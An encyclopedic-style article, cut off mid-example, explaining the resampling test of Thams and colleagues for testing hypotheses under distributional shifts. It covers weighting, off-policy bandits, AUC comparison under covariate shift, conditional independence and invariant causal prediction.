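# Statistical testing under distributional shifts: the resampling test of Thams, Saengkyongam, Pfister and Peters

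## Testing a hypothesis about a distribution that was not sampled

Testing under a distributional shift means using data from one probability distribution to test a hypothesis about another. For example, a hospital may have records of patients whom doctors treated as they saw fit, and want to know how patients would fare under a fixed dosing rule. A government may have data from its current policy and a question about one it is considering. In both cases, there are no data from the distribution of interest, and collecting some may be slow or unethical. Statisticians already had specialised solutions for several such problems. In *Statistical testing under distributional shifts*, Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2023) proposed a general method, which draws a small weighted resample from the available data so that it resembles a sample from the distribution of interest, then runs an ordinary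 test on it.

Nikolaj Thams, Sorawit Saengkyongam, Niklas Pfister and Jonas Peters, all then at the University of Copenhagen, released the first version of "Statistical testing under distributional shifts" in May 2021. While the paper was under review, Thams (2022) included a revised version in his doctoral thesis, *Causality and Distribution Shift*, which Peters supervised. The Journal of the Royal Statistical Society, Series B, published the paper in 2023 (volume 85, issue 3, pages 597–663). The four extended their results from tests to other kinds of statistical inference when revising the paper.

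### Null hypothesis, level and power

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which is a claim about a distribution. Formally, the null hypothesis H₀ is the set of all distributions for which the claim is true. For example, "the mean reward is at most zero" contains every distribution with a mean of zero or less, whatever its shape. The test is a rule that takes a data set and returns 1 (reject the null hypothesis) or 0 (do not reject it).

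Data are random, so any useful test sometimes errs. The level of a test is the highest probability that it rejects a true null hypothesis, and analysts commonly limit it to 5%. Its power is the probability that it rejects a false one. A test that never rejects has a level of zero but no power, so analysts try to get as much power as possible while keeping the level within the limit. A failure to reject is weak evidence for the null hypothesis, since it may only mean that the sample was too small.

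Many standard tests keep their level only approximately, in large samples. A test has pointwise asymptotic level α if, for each distribution in H₀, the probability of rejection is at most α in the limit as the sample grows. The required sample size can differ between distributions. Uniform asymptotic level is stronger because it requires that, for any small margin above α, there is one sample size beyond which the rejection probability stays within that margin for every distribution in H₀.

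### The shift and the weight

In the set-up of Thams and colleagues the n data points are independent draws from an observed distribution Q, while H₀ concerns a target distribution P. The link between them is the shift, a map τ that turns Q into P. The null hypothesis therefore reads

τ(Q) ∈ H₀,

and a test ψ of it has level α if

Pr(ψ rejects, with data from Q) ≤ α for every Q such that τ(Q) ∈ H₀.

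The null hypothesis is about P, but all the data come from Q, so the probability of rejecting the hypothesis depends on Q.

A shift could in principle be any map. The paper deals with shifts that act on the density, the function that gives the relative frequency of each possible data point. If q is the density of Q and p the density of P, the assumption is

p(x) ∝ r(x) · q(x).

The symbol ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor". The function r is the weight, which the paper calls the shift factor. P produces points more often than Q does where r is large, and never produces them where r is zero. The constant doesn't matter for resampling because the draw depends only on the ratios between the points' weights, so weights of 3 and 1 have the same effect as weights of 30 and 10.

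Solving for the weight gives r(x) = p(x)/q(x), which makes sense only if Q can produce every point that P can, because reweighting cannot add points that Q never produces. Even if Q can produce every such point, it may produce some very rarely that P produces often. A few observations then carry very large weights, and anything computed from them is unstable.

Computing r seems to require both densities in full, which would make the method useless in most applications. It does not, provided that the shift is local. Suppose that each data point consists of a context z (what is known about a patient, say), an action a (the treatment) and an outcome y. Any joint density factorises as

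q(z, a, y) = q(z) · q(a | z) · q(y | z, a).

Now replace the rule for choosing actions, q(a | z), by a new rule p(a | z), and leave the rest alone:

p(z, a, y) = q(z) · p(a | z) · q(y | z, a).

On dividing the second line by the first, two of the three factors cancel, and

r(z, a) = p(a | z) / q(a | z).

The weight is the new conditional distribution divided by the old one, so the analyst never has to model how contexts vary across the population or how outcomes depend on context and action, however complicated these may be. This makes the framework practical for data with many variables, where a change of policy may directly change only one or two of them.

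The other factors cancel only if the shift leaves them unchanged, which is an assumption about how the data are generated. Thams et al. justify it with structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and independent noise. Intervening on one variable replaces its conditional distribution given its causes and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. The intervention therefore changes only one factor if the density is factorised into conditionals of each variable given its direct causes. In most other factorisations, the same intervention changes several factors, and a single ratio of conditionals is the wrong weight.

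The paper's introduction inverts the weight, printing it as q divided by p instead of p divided by q, and the error remains in the version in Thams's thesis. The formal definition a few pages later is correct. Someone who implemented the introduction's formula would favour points that are rare under P.

Thams and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the resampling test rejects about as often in large samples as the same test would on real data from P. The conditions depend on whether r is known or has to be estimated. In some applications r is known, meaning the analyst can evaluate it at every observed data point, such as when a computer chose the actions and logged the probabilities, or when an experimenter randomised a treatment. In others the denominator is unknown. For example, nobody recorded the probability that a doctor would prescribe a given dose to a given patient,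 so the analyst has to estimate q(a | z) from data and use an approximate weight. The paper writes the weight as r_q in this case to show that it depends on the unknown Q. The asymptotic guarantees still hold if the estimate improves fast enough with more data.

### Two actions and a fair coin

A very small example shows the quantities at work. A system repeatedly chooses between two actions and records a reward. Its logging policy, the rule in use while the data accumulated, was to toss a fair coin, so q(first) = q(second) = 1/2. The target policy always takes the first action, so p(first) = 1 and p(second) = 0. The null hypothesis might be that the mean reward under the target policy is at most zero. The weights are

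r(first) = 1 / (1/2) = 2 and r(second) = 0 / (1/2) = 0.

Their mean under Q is ½ · 2 + ½ · 0 = 1, as it must be for an exact ratio of two densities. The mean of their squares is

½ · 2² + ½ · 0² = 2.

This second number measures how far the target distribution is from the observed one, and the guarantees of the resampling test require it to be finite. It equals 1 when P and Q are the same and is larger otherwise. In this example, it reflects the fact that only the rounds that used the first action, about 500 of the 1,000 logged, are relevant to the target policy. Those rounds have equal weights, so their rewards are already a sample of what the target policy would earn.

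If the coin had been biased, with probability ε of the first action, the weight on that action would be 1/ε and the mean squared weight would be ε · (1/ε)² = 1/ε. This mean is 10 if the logging policy takes the first action one time in ten, and 100 if it takes it one time in a hundred. If ε = 0, the weight is undefined. The direction of a shift matters for the same reason. Data from the coin-tossing policy can inform a test about the always-first policy, but the reverse is impossible because data from the always-first policy include no rewards for the second action.

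If the analyst has the shift wrong, Thams and colleagues point out, the guarantees still hold, but for the distribution τ(Q) that the weights actually produce instead of the intended P. In the example, suppose the target policy takes the first action 75% of the time. If the analyst assumes that a fair coin chose the actions in the data, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5. But if the coin actually chose the first action 60% of the time, the two actions occur under τ(Q) in the proportion 1.5 · 0.6 to 0.5 · 0.4, or 0.9 to 0.2. The test is then valid for a policy that takes the first action about 82% of the time, instead of the intended 75%.

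The analyst can check for an error of this sort because the log shows how often each action occurred. A change in the part assumed to be fixed is harder to detect. If customers respond differently once the new policy is in force, the conditional distribution of rewards also shifts, and the analyst cannot detect this from data sampled from Q, however large the sample.

### A real target or a convenient one

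The target distribution may result from what Thams calls "the world changing", or from a fictional change that the modeller introduces.

The most obvious case is a real change in distribution, where the hypothesis concerns P itself. An analyst might test whether a new decision policy would earn more than the present one, or whether one predictive model would beat another on a population with a different mix of ages. The analyst cannot choose P in this case. If the new policy relies on actions that the old one almost never took, the weights are extreme and there may be too little relevant data to answer the question.

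When the change is fictional, the claim concerns Q, the distribution that produced the data, and P is an auxiliary device. Some claims about Q are awkward to test directly but become simple to test when restated as claims about a suitable P. The paper's main example is conditional independence. To test whether a treatment and an outcome are related among patients with equally severe disease, one can construct a distribution in which treatment no longer depends on severity and run an ordinary independence test there.

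Such a translation is sound under one condition. Write H₀^Q for the original null hypothesis about Q and H₀^P for the new one about P. Every distribution in H₀^Q must land in H₀^P when the shift is applied:

τ(H₀^Q) ⊆ H₀^P.

If this holds, evidence against the translated hypothesis is also evidence against the original, and a test with the right level for the translated hypothesis has the right level for the original. The condition guarantees only the level. Some distributions that violate the original null hypothesis may also belong to H₀^P, and the test will have no power to detect them.

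When P is hypothetical, the analyst can choose it. Several choices of P will usually suit the same question, so the analyst can pick one close to Q, for example by matching the distributions of single variables, to keep the weights moderate. Resampling can also reduce computation, since the resample is often much smaller than the original data set and some tests are slow on large samples.

Neither use always requires weights. If the shift adds a fixed amount to one variable, and the hypothesis concerns only that variable, one can add that amount to every observation and test the shifted data. Such shortcuts mostly fail when a conditional distribution changes, or when the variable that changes is not one of those under test.

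### From importance sampling to resampled tests

Reweighting data from one distribution to learn about another is an old idea. Importance sampling, for which Thams cites work by Horvitz and Thompson from 1952, estimates a mean under P from data under Q. Let T be any reasonably well-behaved function of a data point, and let r equal p/q exactly. Multiplying q by r then gives back p, so weighting each value of T by r and averaging under Q has the same result as averaging T under P:

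E_P[T(X)] = E_Q[r(X) · T(X)].

The average of r(X)·T(X) over the data from Q therefore approaches the mean of T(X) under P. In the coin example, this means doubling each reward that followed the first action, setting the others to zero, and averaging over all rounds.

Weighting works for means and for tests that reduce to a mean, but many tests don't reduce to one. A rank test, for instance, compares each observation with all the others, so there is no single term in a sum to weight. A test also needs a rejection threshold, and textbook thresholds assume independent, unweighted draws. It is simpler to leave the test as it is and change the data that go into it.

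The tool for this, sampling importance resampling (SIR), came from Bayesian computation. Donald Rubin described it in a 1987 comment on a paper by Tanner and Wong (1987) about data augmentation, an iterative method for computing with missing data. He offered SIR as a non-iterative alternative for cases where only a modest share of the information is missing. SIR draws a large sample from a convenient distribution, then draws a smaller sample from those points, with probabilities proportional to the ratio of the desired density to the convenient one.

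Smith and Gelfand (1991), in *Bayes Theorem from a Sampling-Resampling Perspective*, explained why this works. The scheme draws one point, choosing xᵢ with probability r(xᵢ)/Σⱼ r(xⱼ). The chance that the drawn point is at most c is the total weight of the points up to c divided by the total weight of all points. As n grows, this fraction approaches the probability that P assigns to values up to c, so the drawn point behaves approximately like a draw from P. Any constant factor in r cancels. Smith and Gelfand used the scheme to turn a sample from a parameter's prior distribution into a sample from its posterior, with the likelihood as the weight. They warned that n must be larger the less the two densities resemble each other, which also applies to testing.

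That warning matters less in Bayesian computation, because a computer generates the first sample and can generate more. An analyst testing a hypothesis about P has only the n observations collected under Q, and usually cannot get more.

Skare, Bølviken and Holden (2003), in *Improved Sampling‐Importance Resampling and Reduced Bias Importance Sampling*, adjusted the resampling probabilities and showed that the adjusted scheme converges faster. Earlier results of this type hold the resample size m fixed while n goes to infinity, and conclude that the m resampled points come to behave like m independent draws from P. This is not enough for a test. If m is fixed at 20, the power can never exceed what the target test, the existing test for data from P, achieves on 20 observations, however large n becomes. A guarantee of asymptotic level does not cover m = 20 either, because it concerns growing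 samples. Thams and colleagues therefore let m and n grow together. Each further draw adds to the discrepancy between the resample and a genuine sample from P, so they require m to grow more slowly than the square root of n to keep the total negligible.

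## Testing new decision policies and comparing models under covariate shift

The weight is easiest to obtain in off-policy testing, because the analyst often knows both decision rules. The standard model is the contextual bandit. In each round, a system observes a context z, chooses an action a with probability q(a | z), and receives a reward that depends on both. It does not observe the rewards that other actions would have produced. A new policy p(a | z) changes only the choice of action, so the weight of a logged round is p(a | z)/q(a | z).

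### Three tests on a simulated bandit

Thams and colleagues simulated 30,000 rounds with four actions. The context z was three independent standard normal variables, and the reward was β_a · z plus standard normal noise, with a different coefficient vector β_a for each action. The logging policy chose uniformly among the four actions, so the weight was 4 · p(a | z), which is at most 4. They set the resample size to √n, about 173, and ran each experiment 500 times with a 5% limit on false rejections.

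The first experiment tested whether the mean reward under a new policy is at most zero. The target policies had the form

p(a | z) ∝ exp(δ β_a · z).

At δ = 0 the policy is uniform and its mean reward is zero. As δ grows, it moves towards always taking the best action. The target test was the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the rewards by absolute size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative rewards. It held its level at δ = 0 and rejected more often as δ increased.

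The signed-rank test is a test of the mean only if the rewards are distributed symmetrically. They are at δ = 0, where each action's reward is normal with mean zero, so the simulation could not reveal a problem. But if a policy's reward is 1 in nine rounds out of ten and −9 in the tenth, its mean reward is zero, and a signed-rank test on 173 such rewards would almost always indicate that the mean is positive. Resampling does not correct this, since it guarantees only that the test rejects about as often as it would on real data from P. A t-test is a safer target test for a hypothesis about the mean.

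An analyst may also want to know whether the new policy would produce different rewards from the current one. To test this, one can split the log in two, leave one part as it is, resample the other with the weights, and apply a two-sample test. Thams and colleagues tried two. The Mann-Whitney test estimates the probability that a random reward from one sample exceeds a random reward from the other, and rejects if this is far from one half. The second test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole distributions through a similarity function k:

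MMD² = E k(R, R′) + E k(S, S′) − 2 E k(R, S),

where R and R′ are independent rewards under one policy, and S and S′ under the other. With the Gaussian similarity function they used, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

When the new policy raised the mean reward, both the Mann-Whitney and MMD tests detected the difference, and Mann-Whitney had more power. In the last experiment, the new policy changed only the variance of the reward, by choosing one action more often than the others regardless of context. Every action had a mean reward of zero, but the favoured action's rewards varied less. The MMD test detected this change. The Mann-Whitney test could not, because draws from two distributions that are both symmetric about zero exceed each other equally often. An average of weighted rewards would also have missed the change, so this experiment is a better argument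 for a general method than the one in which the mean changed.

### When weighting all the data is better

A hypothesis about a mean doesn't need resampling, because importance sampling already estimates the mean of f(X) under P from all n points. Statisticians often call it inverse probability weighting (IPW) in this setting. The estimate is

T = (1/n) Σᵢ r(Xᵢ) f(Xᵢ),

with r scaled to be the exact ratio of densities. The terms are independent and identically distributed, so if their variance σ² is finite, the central limit theorem gives the 95% confidence interval

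T ± 1.96 σ/√n.

The test rejects a hypothesised mean that lies outside the interval. The paper's preprint divides σ² by a further √n, which would make the interval too narrow. Large weights inflate σ², so IPW needs a condition much like that of the resampling test, which is that the mean squared weight is finite. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proved a sharp version of this condition for the weighted distribution function, which estimates the share of P below each value. That estimate's error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n if and only if the mean squared weight is finite, regardless of the largest possible weight.

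If the weights are moderate, IPW has a large advantage because it uses every observation. In the bandit simulation with δ = 0, the standard error of a mean over 173 resampled rewards is about 13 times that of the mean over all 30,000. Thams and colleagues acknowledge that resampling may reduce power in such settings. For weights with a known ceiling M, they also propose rejection sampling, which avoids some of this loss and still works with an ordinary target test. It keeps each point with probability r/M, and the points it keeps are exact independent draws from P. With the bandit's ceiling of 4, it would keep about 7,500 rounds instead of 173 for any target policy.

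Extreme weights favour the other side. To compare the methods, Thams and colleagues drew only 100 points from a model with three normal variables:

- X₁ has mean 1 and variance 3.
- X₂ is X₁ plus noise of variance 4.
- X₃ is X₂ − X₁ plus noise of variance 1.

The shift is an intervention that sets X₂ to μ plus noise of variance 1, regardless of X₁. The mean of X₃ then becomes μ − 1, so the null hypothesis that this mean is zero holds only at μ = 1. Thams et al. tried both plain inverse probability weighting (IPW) and clipped IPW, which reduces the ten largest weights to the value of the tenth largest. They chose the resample size with a heuristic that enlarges the resample until it no longer matches the intended distribution of X₂.

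All three methods rejected about 5% of the time at μ = 1 and had similar power for slightly larger μ. As μ grew further, plain IPW lost power, while the power of clipped IPW and of resampling approached 100%. The difference arises because the mean squared weight grows quickly with μ. Under the model it is 4 · exp((μ − 1)²), which is 4 at μ = 1, about 11 at μ = 2 and about 218 at μ = 3. It is finite for every μ, as the theory requires, but at 218, with only 100 observations, one or two points can determine the estimate. The estimated variance is then so large that the interval rarely excludes zero.

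This is evidence that resampling keeps its power under extreme weights, but it is little evidence about the level, because the null hypothesis was true only where the weights were mild. When μ is large, few points lie near it, so clipping and resampling both produce a distribution between Q and P. A mean anywhere between zero and μ − 1 is enough to reject the value zero correctly. If the null hypothesis had been that the mean is μ − 1, which is true, the same bias could have caused false rejections.

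IPW and resampling are also more closely related than the comparison suggests. When resampling with replacement from a fixed data set, the average over the draws converges to the IPW estimate (with the weights scaled to sum to one) as the number of draws grows.

### Comparing two predictive models

Resampling is more useful when the statistic is not an average over data points. An example is the area under the curve (AUC), a common score for classifiers. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative case. Because AUC compares pairs of cases, it can't be calculated for each observation separately, as squared error can.

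The AUC depends on the population as well as the model. If a hospital's patients are easier to tell apart than a clinic's, the same classifier will have a higher AUC at the hospital. In *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*, Li, Gatsonis and colleagues (2023) made this point about moving a model to a new population and proposed estimators for its AUC there. In *An Estimand-Focused Approach for AUC Generalization and Cross-Study Benchmarking*, Liu, Mao and Wang (2025) argued that analysts should name the target population in advance, since otherwise differences between studies may reflect their patients instead of the biomarkers under study.

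Thams and colleagues tested which of two trained models would have the higher AUC after a covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of the outcome given the inputs does not. Half of their inputs came from a cluster centred at (3, 3) and half from one centred at (−3, −3), and the label depended on the inputs differently in each cluster. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest on 2,000 points and kept 1,000 for testing. The target distribution contained only the cluster at (3, 3). The target test was DeLong's test, which compares the AUCs of two models on the same cases.

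| Data given to DeLong's test | Runs (of 500) in which logistic regression came out better |
|---|---|
| Test points resampled with the weights | 87.4% |
| Real sample from the target distribution | 100% |
| Test points without correction | 0% |

An analyst who ignored the shift would never have concluded that logistic regression is better, although it is the better model for the target population. But this shift is easy to correct for, because the weight is almost exactly 2 for points in the remaining cluster and almost zero for the others. Roughly half of the test points are therefore effectively a sample from P, and rejection sampling would have kept about 500 points. The experiment also assumed a known weight and included no case in which the null hypothesis was true, so it measured power but not level.

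The paper motivates resampling here by noting that IPW needs a score that is an average over single observations. That is true of its simple form, but one can weight pairs instead. With s for the model's score, i running over the positive cases and j over the negative ones, the weighted estimate of the AUC is

Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢ rⱼ · 1{s(xᵢ) > s(xⱼ)} / Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢ rⱼ,

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This uses all the data. The difficulty is the standard error, because each case appears in many pairs and the terms are no longer independent. The interval for a mean does not apply, and a comparison of two models must also allow for the fact that both scored the same cases.

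Statisticians have worked on this variance problem for particular settings. Generalized prediction-powered inference combines labelled cases with a model's predictions for unlabelled ones. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends it to the AUC under covariate shift, with simulations on 50,000 cases. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) takes its point estimate from an estimated curve but uses a separate estimator of the AUC for the standard errors and confidence intervals. A purpose-built method is probably better for a large sample and a standard score such as the AUC. Resampling is more attractive for an unusual score that has a test but no theory for a weighted version.

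The same trade-off arises when testing whether a proposed regression function is correct for the target population. Hou and Xia (2026), in *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift*, fit a flexible regression to all the source data, with the weights capped at a chosen maximum. They then use a bootstrap, repeating the fit with random multipliers on the observations, to estimate how far the fitted curve would differ from the truth by chance. The test rejects a proposed function if it is further than this from the fitted curve, measured over the distribution of target inputs.

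### Checking the assumed weight

All of these methods can fail if the weight is wrong. According to *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022), a weighted AUC can perform poorly if the model for the density ratio fits badly. Resampling has the same weakness. With data from Q alone, the analyst can make a partial check by testing whether the resample has the intended conditional distribution, as the heuristic for choosing the resample size does. The analyst needs data from P to test whether the parts assumed to be fixed are the same under P.

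In *Density Ratio Permutation Tests with connections to distributional shifts*, Bordino and Berrett (2025) test the null hypothesis p ∝ r · q using independent samples from both distributions. Their method generalises the ordinary permutation test, which pools two samples, shuffles their labels, and checks whether the real labelling is unusual among the shuffled ones. Uniform shuffling is right only when the two distributions are equal. If the pool holds one point from each distribution, with weights r of 3 and 1, and the assumed ratio is correct, then the point with weight 3 came from P with probability 3/4. In general, the chance that a given set of points is the sample from P is proportional to the product of their weights, so the test shuffles the labels with those probabilities.

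Thams and colleagues draw their resample by the same rule: they choose a set of m different data points with probability proportional to the product of the points' weights. The difference is that Bordino and Berrett apply the rule to a pool that contains real observations from P. Under the null hypothesis the true labelling is itself a draw from the shuffling distribution, so the comparison is fair at any sample size. With H shuffles and a statistic T that is large when the samples disagree with r, the p-value is

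(1 + number of shuffles with T at least as large as observed) / (1 + H).

When r is known, the probability that this p-value is 5% or less is at most 5% for any choice of T, with no condition on the moments of the weights. Listing all the labellings is infeasible, so the algorithm repeatedly proposes to swap a point labelled P with one labelled Q. Bordino and Berrett designed the swaps so that the guarantee holds for any number of them, although making too few reduces the test's power.

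They chose not to resample one sample and compare it with the other, because that throws data away. In a simulation with 250 points from each distribution, their test had clearly more power than an MMD test run after rejection sampling. In one of the settings, rejection sampling would keep only about a third of the points from Q. They did not compare their test with the resampling scheme of Thams and colleagues.

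The exact guarantee no longer holds when r has to be estimated. In another simulation, a logistic model that could not represent the true ratio led to false rejections in 52% of runs when it was fitted to samples of size 100, and in 14% with samples of size 2,000. With a more flexible estimator, the false rejection rate was between 5.5% and 9.5%.

Under covariate shift, the analyst needs to check that the ratio of the input distributions is right and that the distribution of the outcome given the inputs has stayed the same. Unlabelled inputs from the target population are enough for the first check, but the second also requires target outcomes. An ordinary two-sample test on inputs and outcomes together is unsuitable for the second check because, as *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) points out, it may reject merely because the inputs differ. That paper corrects for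 the difference with density-ratio weights. *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (2026) instead measures the discrepancy between the two conditional distributions at each input value and averages it over the inputs, and *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) uses generative models.

The density ratio permutation test can also do this, with the ratio of the input distributions as r. With 2,000 observations from data on diamond prices, it detected a change in the outcome distribution in about 67% to 72% of runs, depending on how Bordino and Berrett estimated the ratio. A rival test based on conformal prediction, which builds prediction sets from past errors, detected the change in 93% to 97% of runs. Its false rejection rate reached 11% at one sample size with the simpler ratio estimate, but stayed below 7% with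 the more flexible one.

For a model already in use, outcomes arrive gradually. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor that adapts to mild covariate shifts and raises an alarm when new cases remain surprising after reweighting. A second monitor uses only the inputs. If the main alarm sounds while the inputs look stable, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If the inputs have also changed, they may have moved beyond the range that reweighting can handle.

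When only a few labelled target cases are available, Pournaderi suggests comparing a model's error distribution on them with its weighted error distribution on the source data. A large gap is evidence against the weights or the covariate-shift assumption. The check has little power with so few cases, and passing it does not validate the weights or the assumption.

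## Testing conditional independence and causal structure

The applications so far concerned a real target distribution. In tests of conditional independence, the target P is only a device for testing a claim about the observed distribution Q. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if X adds no information about Y for someone who already knows Z:

q(y | x, z) = q(y | z).

Many causal questions are questions about conditional independence. Suppose X is a randomised treatment, Y is the outcome, and Z is a mediator, a variable through which the treatment may act. If X and Y are dependent given Z, the treatment has a direct effect that bypasses Z, provided Z and Y have no hidden common cause.

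### Replacing one conditional distribution

Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020 that conditional independence can't be tested without further assumptions. For continuous variables, if a test rejects at most 5% of the time under every conditionally independent distribution, it also rejects at most 5% of the time under every dependent one, however large the sample. This is because a tiny change to Z could encode the value of X in Z's distant decimal places. Z would then determine X, so conditional independence would hold. Data from the altered distribution would look just like the original data, so a test would reject both equally often.

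Knowing one conditional distribution rules out such cases. Thams and colleagues assume that the analyst knows q(z | x), or can estimate it well. Any joint density factorises as

q(x, y, z) = q(x) · q(z | x) · q(y | x, z).

Now replace q(z | x) by a fixed density φ(z), which means giving each data point the weight φ(z)/q(z | x). The target density is

p(x, y, z) = q(x) · φ(z) · q(y | x, z).

If X and Y are conditionally independent under Q, the last factor is q(y | z). Integrating over z then gives

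p(x, y) = q(x) · ∫ φ(z) q(y | z) dz.

The integral does not involve x, so X and Y are independent under P. An ordinary independence test on the resample therefore also tests conditional independence under Q. The factorisation holds for every joint density, so this argument needs no causal assumptions.

In a trial where the chance of treatment depends on a patient's characteristics Z, the analyst knows q(x | z) instead. Replacing it with a fixed density φ(x) works in the same way. If Z includes all the relevant covariates, this tests whether the treatment has any effect. If the analyst knows neither conditional and has to estimate one, the method is most promising when there are many more observations of X and Z than of all three variables.

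### When the dependence disappears

The reduction preserves the level but not always the power. Suppose that X and Z are binary and Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Given Z, X determines Y completely, so the null hypothesis is clearly false. Under P, let π be the probability that Z is 1. Then

Pr(Y = 1 | X = 0) = π and Pr(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1 − π.

If the new Z is a fair coin, both probabilities are 50%, so X and Y are independent under P and no amount of data will reveal the dependence. If the coin is biased, with π = 0.8, the two probabilities are 80% and 20%, and X and Y are dependent under P.

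If Z is a fair coin in the data, making it a fair coin in the target distribution too would keep the weights moderate, but it is the only choice that leaves the test with no power. The biased coin raises the mean squared weight only from 1 to 1.36 if Z was independent of X. Thams et al. suggest searching for the target distribution that gives the smallest p-value. This could find the biased coin, but the search and the final test should use separate data, because the smallest of many p-values is below 5% too often when the null hypothesis is true.

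### A comparison with existing tests

Thams and colleagues compared the reduction with existing conditional independence tests on samples of only 150 observations. X came from an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred at −2 and 2, and the other variables were

Z = −X² + noise and Y = sin(Z) + θXᵏ + noise,

where k was 1 or 2 and both noise terms had variance 4. The new density for Z was normal, with the mean and variance of the observed Z. They ran two tests on the resample: a correlation test, and one based on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect dependence of any form. The competitors used all 150 observations. The generalised covariance measure (GCM) regresses X and Y on Z and checks whether the residuals are correlated, and the kernel conditional independence test (KCI) also looks for nonlinear dependence.

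With a linear effect (k = 1), the power of the resampling tests approached 100% as θ grew, but GCM and KCI reached high power at smaller effects. With a quadratic effect, the correlation test and GCM had little or no power, because the effect is the same for positive and negative X. HSIC did slightly better than KCI. The resampling tests, including a version of HSIC with an estimated q(z | x), kept roughly the right level at θ = 0.

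This is weak evidence that reweighting controls the level, because the data needed almost no correction. At θ = 0, the mean of Y given X is −e⁻² · sin(X²), which stays within 0.14 of zero, while the noise in Y has a standard deviation of 2. An ordinary independence test on the raw data would rarely have detected such a small dependence, so it would also have kept its level.

The experiment also falls outside the theory, which requires a finite mean squared weight. When X is large, Z is usually near −X², so a moderate value of Z is extremely rare. The weights at such points grow like exp(X⁴/8), too fast for the thin tails of X to compensate, so the mean squared weight is infinite. Thams and colleagues note that the analyst can usually avoid this problem by choosing a target with thin enough tails, but here the mean is infinite whatever density φ replaces q(z | x).

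### Independences that appear only after an intervention

Some causal questions have no answer in terms of conditional independence. In a well-known example that Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl published in 1991, four observed variables form a chain,

X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄,

and a hidden variable H affects both X₂ and X₄. The question is whether X₁ also affects X₄ directly.

The chain makes X₁ and X₄ dependent. Conditioning on X₂ blocks the chain but connects X₁ and X₄ through H. If X₂ is high although X₁ is low, H is probably high, so X₄ is likely to be high too. Conditioning on X₃ has a similar effect, since X₃ carries information about X₂. Thus X₁ and X₄ are dependent whichever observed variables the analyst conditions on, with or without a direct effect.

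If there is no direct effect, however, the observed distribution satisfies another kind of equation, the Verma constraint:

∫ q(x₂ | x₁) q(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃) dx₂ = f(x₃, x₄),

where the function f does not depend on x₁. The constraint is easier to understand through an intervention. If an experimenter set X₃ at random, the chain would break between X₂ and X₃. There would be no need to condition on X₂, so H would not connect X₁ to X₄ either, and the two would be independent. Ilya Shpitser and Pearl called this a dormant independence. In terms of densities, replacing q(x₃ | x₂) by a fixed p(x₃) and integrating over x₂ gives

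p(x₁, x₃, x₄) = q(x₁) · p(x₃) · f(x₃, x₄),

so X₁ is independent of X₃ and X₄ together. Nobody has to run the experiment. The analyst resamples with weights p(x₃)/q(x₃ | x₂) and tests whether X₁ and X₄ are independent.

Thams and colleagues tried this on three kinds of simulated data, estimating q(x₃ | x₂) each time:

- **Binary variables.** With Fisher's exact test, resampling could tell whether the direct effect was present. A likelihood-ratio test designed for binary data had more power, though it did not quite keep its level in small samples.
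- **Linear Gaussian variables.** A correlation test on the resample also worked, but a specialised method that scores the two graphs by their likelihood again had more power.
- **Nonlinear, non-Gaussian variables.** Resampling had the correct level, and its power grew with the sample size. Thams et al. knew of no other test for this case.

The level was hard to maintain here, at least in the Gaussian case, where X₁ and X₄ are strongly dependent in the raw data even without a direct effect. The test rejected too often in small Gaussian samples when the heuristic chose the resample size. The choice of target distribution may have contributed. The new X₃ had the same distribution as the observed one, with a variance of 7, but a formula in the paper's appendix shows that the mean squared weight in this model is finite only if the new variance is below 2. A standard normal target would have given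 a mean squared weight of 4.

### An artificial second environment

Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in 2016, looks for the direct causes of an outcome Y among a set of candidate variables. It uses data from several environments, such as different experimental conditions, that leave the mechanism producing Y unchanged, so the distribution of Y given its direct causes is the same in every environment. The distribution often differs given other sets of variables. ICP tests every set of candidates for this invariance and returns only the variables that all accepted sets share. If each test has a level of 5%, the true set of causes passes at least 95% of the time, and whenever it passes, the output contains no false causes.

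Thams and colleagues extend invariant causal prediction (ICP) to data from a single environment, if the analyst knows the conditional distribution of one variable given its causes. The original data serve as the first environment. To create the second, the analyst changes this conditional distribution and resamples the data accordingly, which imitates an intervention on that variable.

They simulated 1,000 observations from a linear Gaussian model in which X₂ and X₃ cause Y, X₁ and X₃ cause X₂, and X₄ is an effect of Y, X₂ and X₃. The second environment was a resample of 30 points in which the effect of X₃ on X₂ had the opposite sign. For comparison, they also ran ICP with 30 real draws from the target distribution. The results over 500 runs were:

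| Output of ICP | With the resample | With real draws |
|---|---|---|
| X₂ only | 54.2% | 40.6% |
| X₂ and X₃ (all the true causes) | 26.2% | 42.0% |
| Nothing | 15.4% | 11.6% |
| X₃ only | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| A set with a false cause | 0.4% | 1.6% |

The paper's text gives 4.2% as the share of resampling runs whose output was not a subset of the true causes, but according to its table the share is 0.4%. The 4.2% figure is correct only if "X₃ only" counts as an error, although X₃ is a true cause. Both figures are below the permitted 5%.

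Tests on the resample found both causes less often than tests on real draws from the target distribution, because the data contained no points in some regions where that distribution has substantial probability. This mismatch did not invalidate the test's level, because the weights depend only on X₁, X₂ and X₃, and selecting points by those values leaves the distribution of Y given X₂ and X₃ unchanged, even if the weights are wrong.

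The method can also fail to find anything. Thams and colleagues give the example

X₄ → Y → X₁ → X₂ ← X₃,

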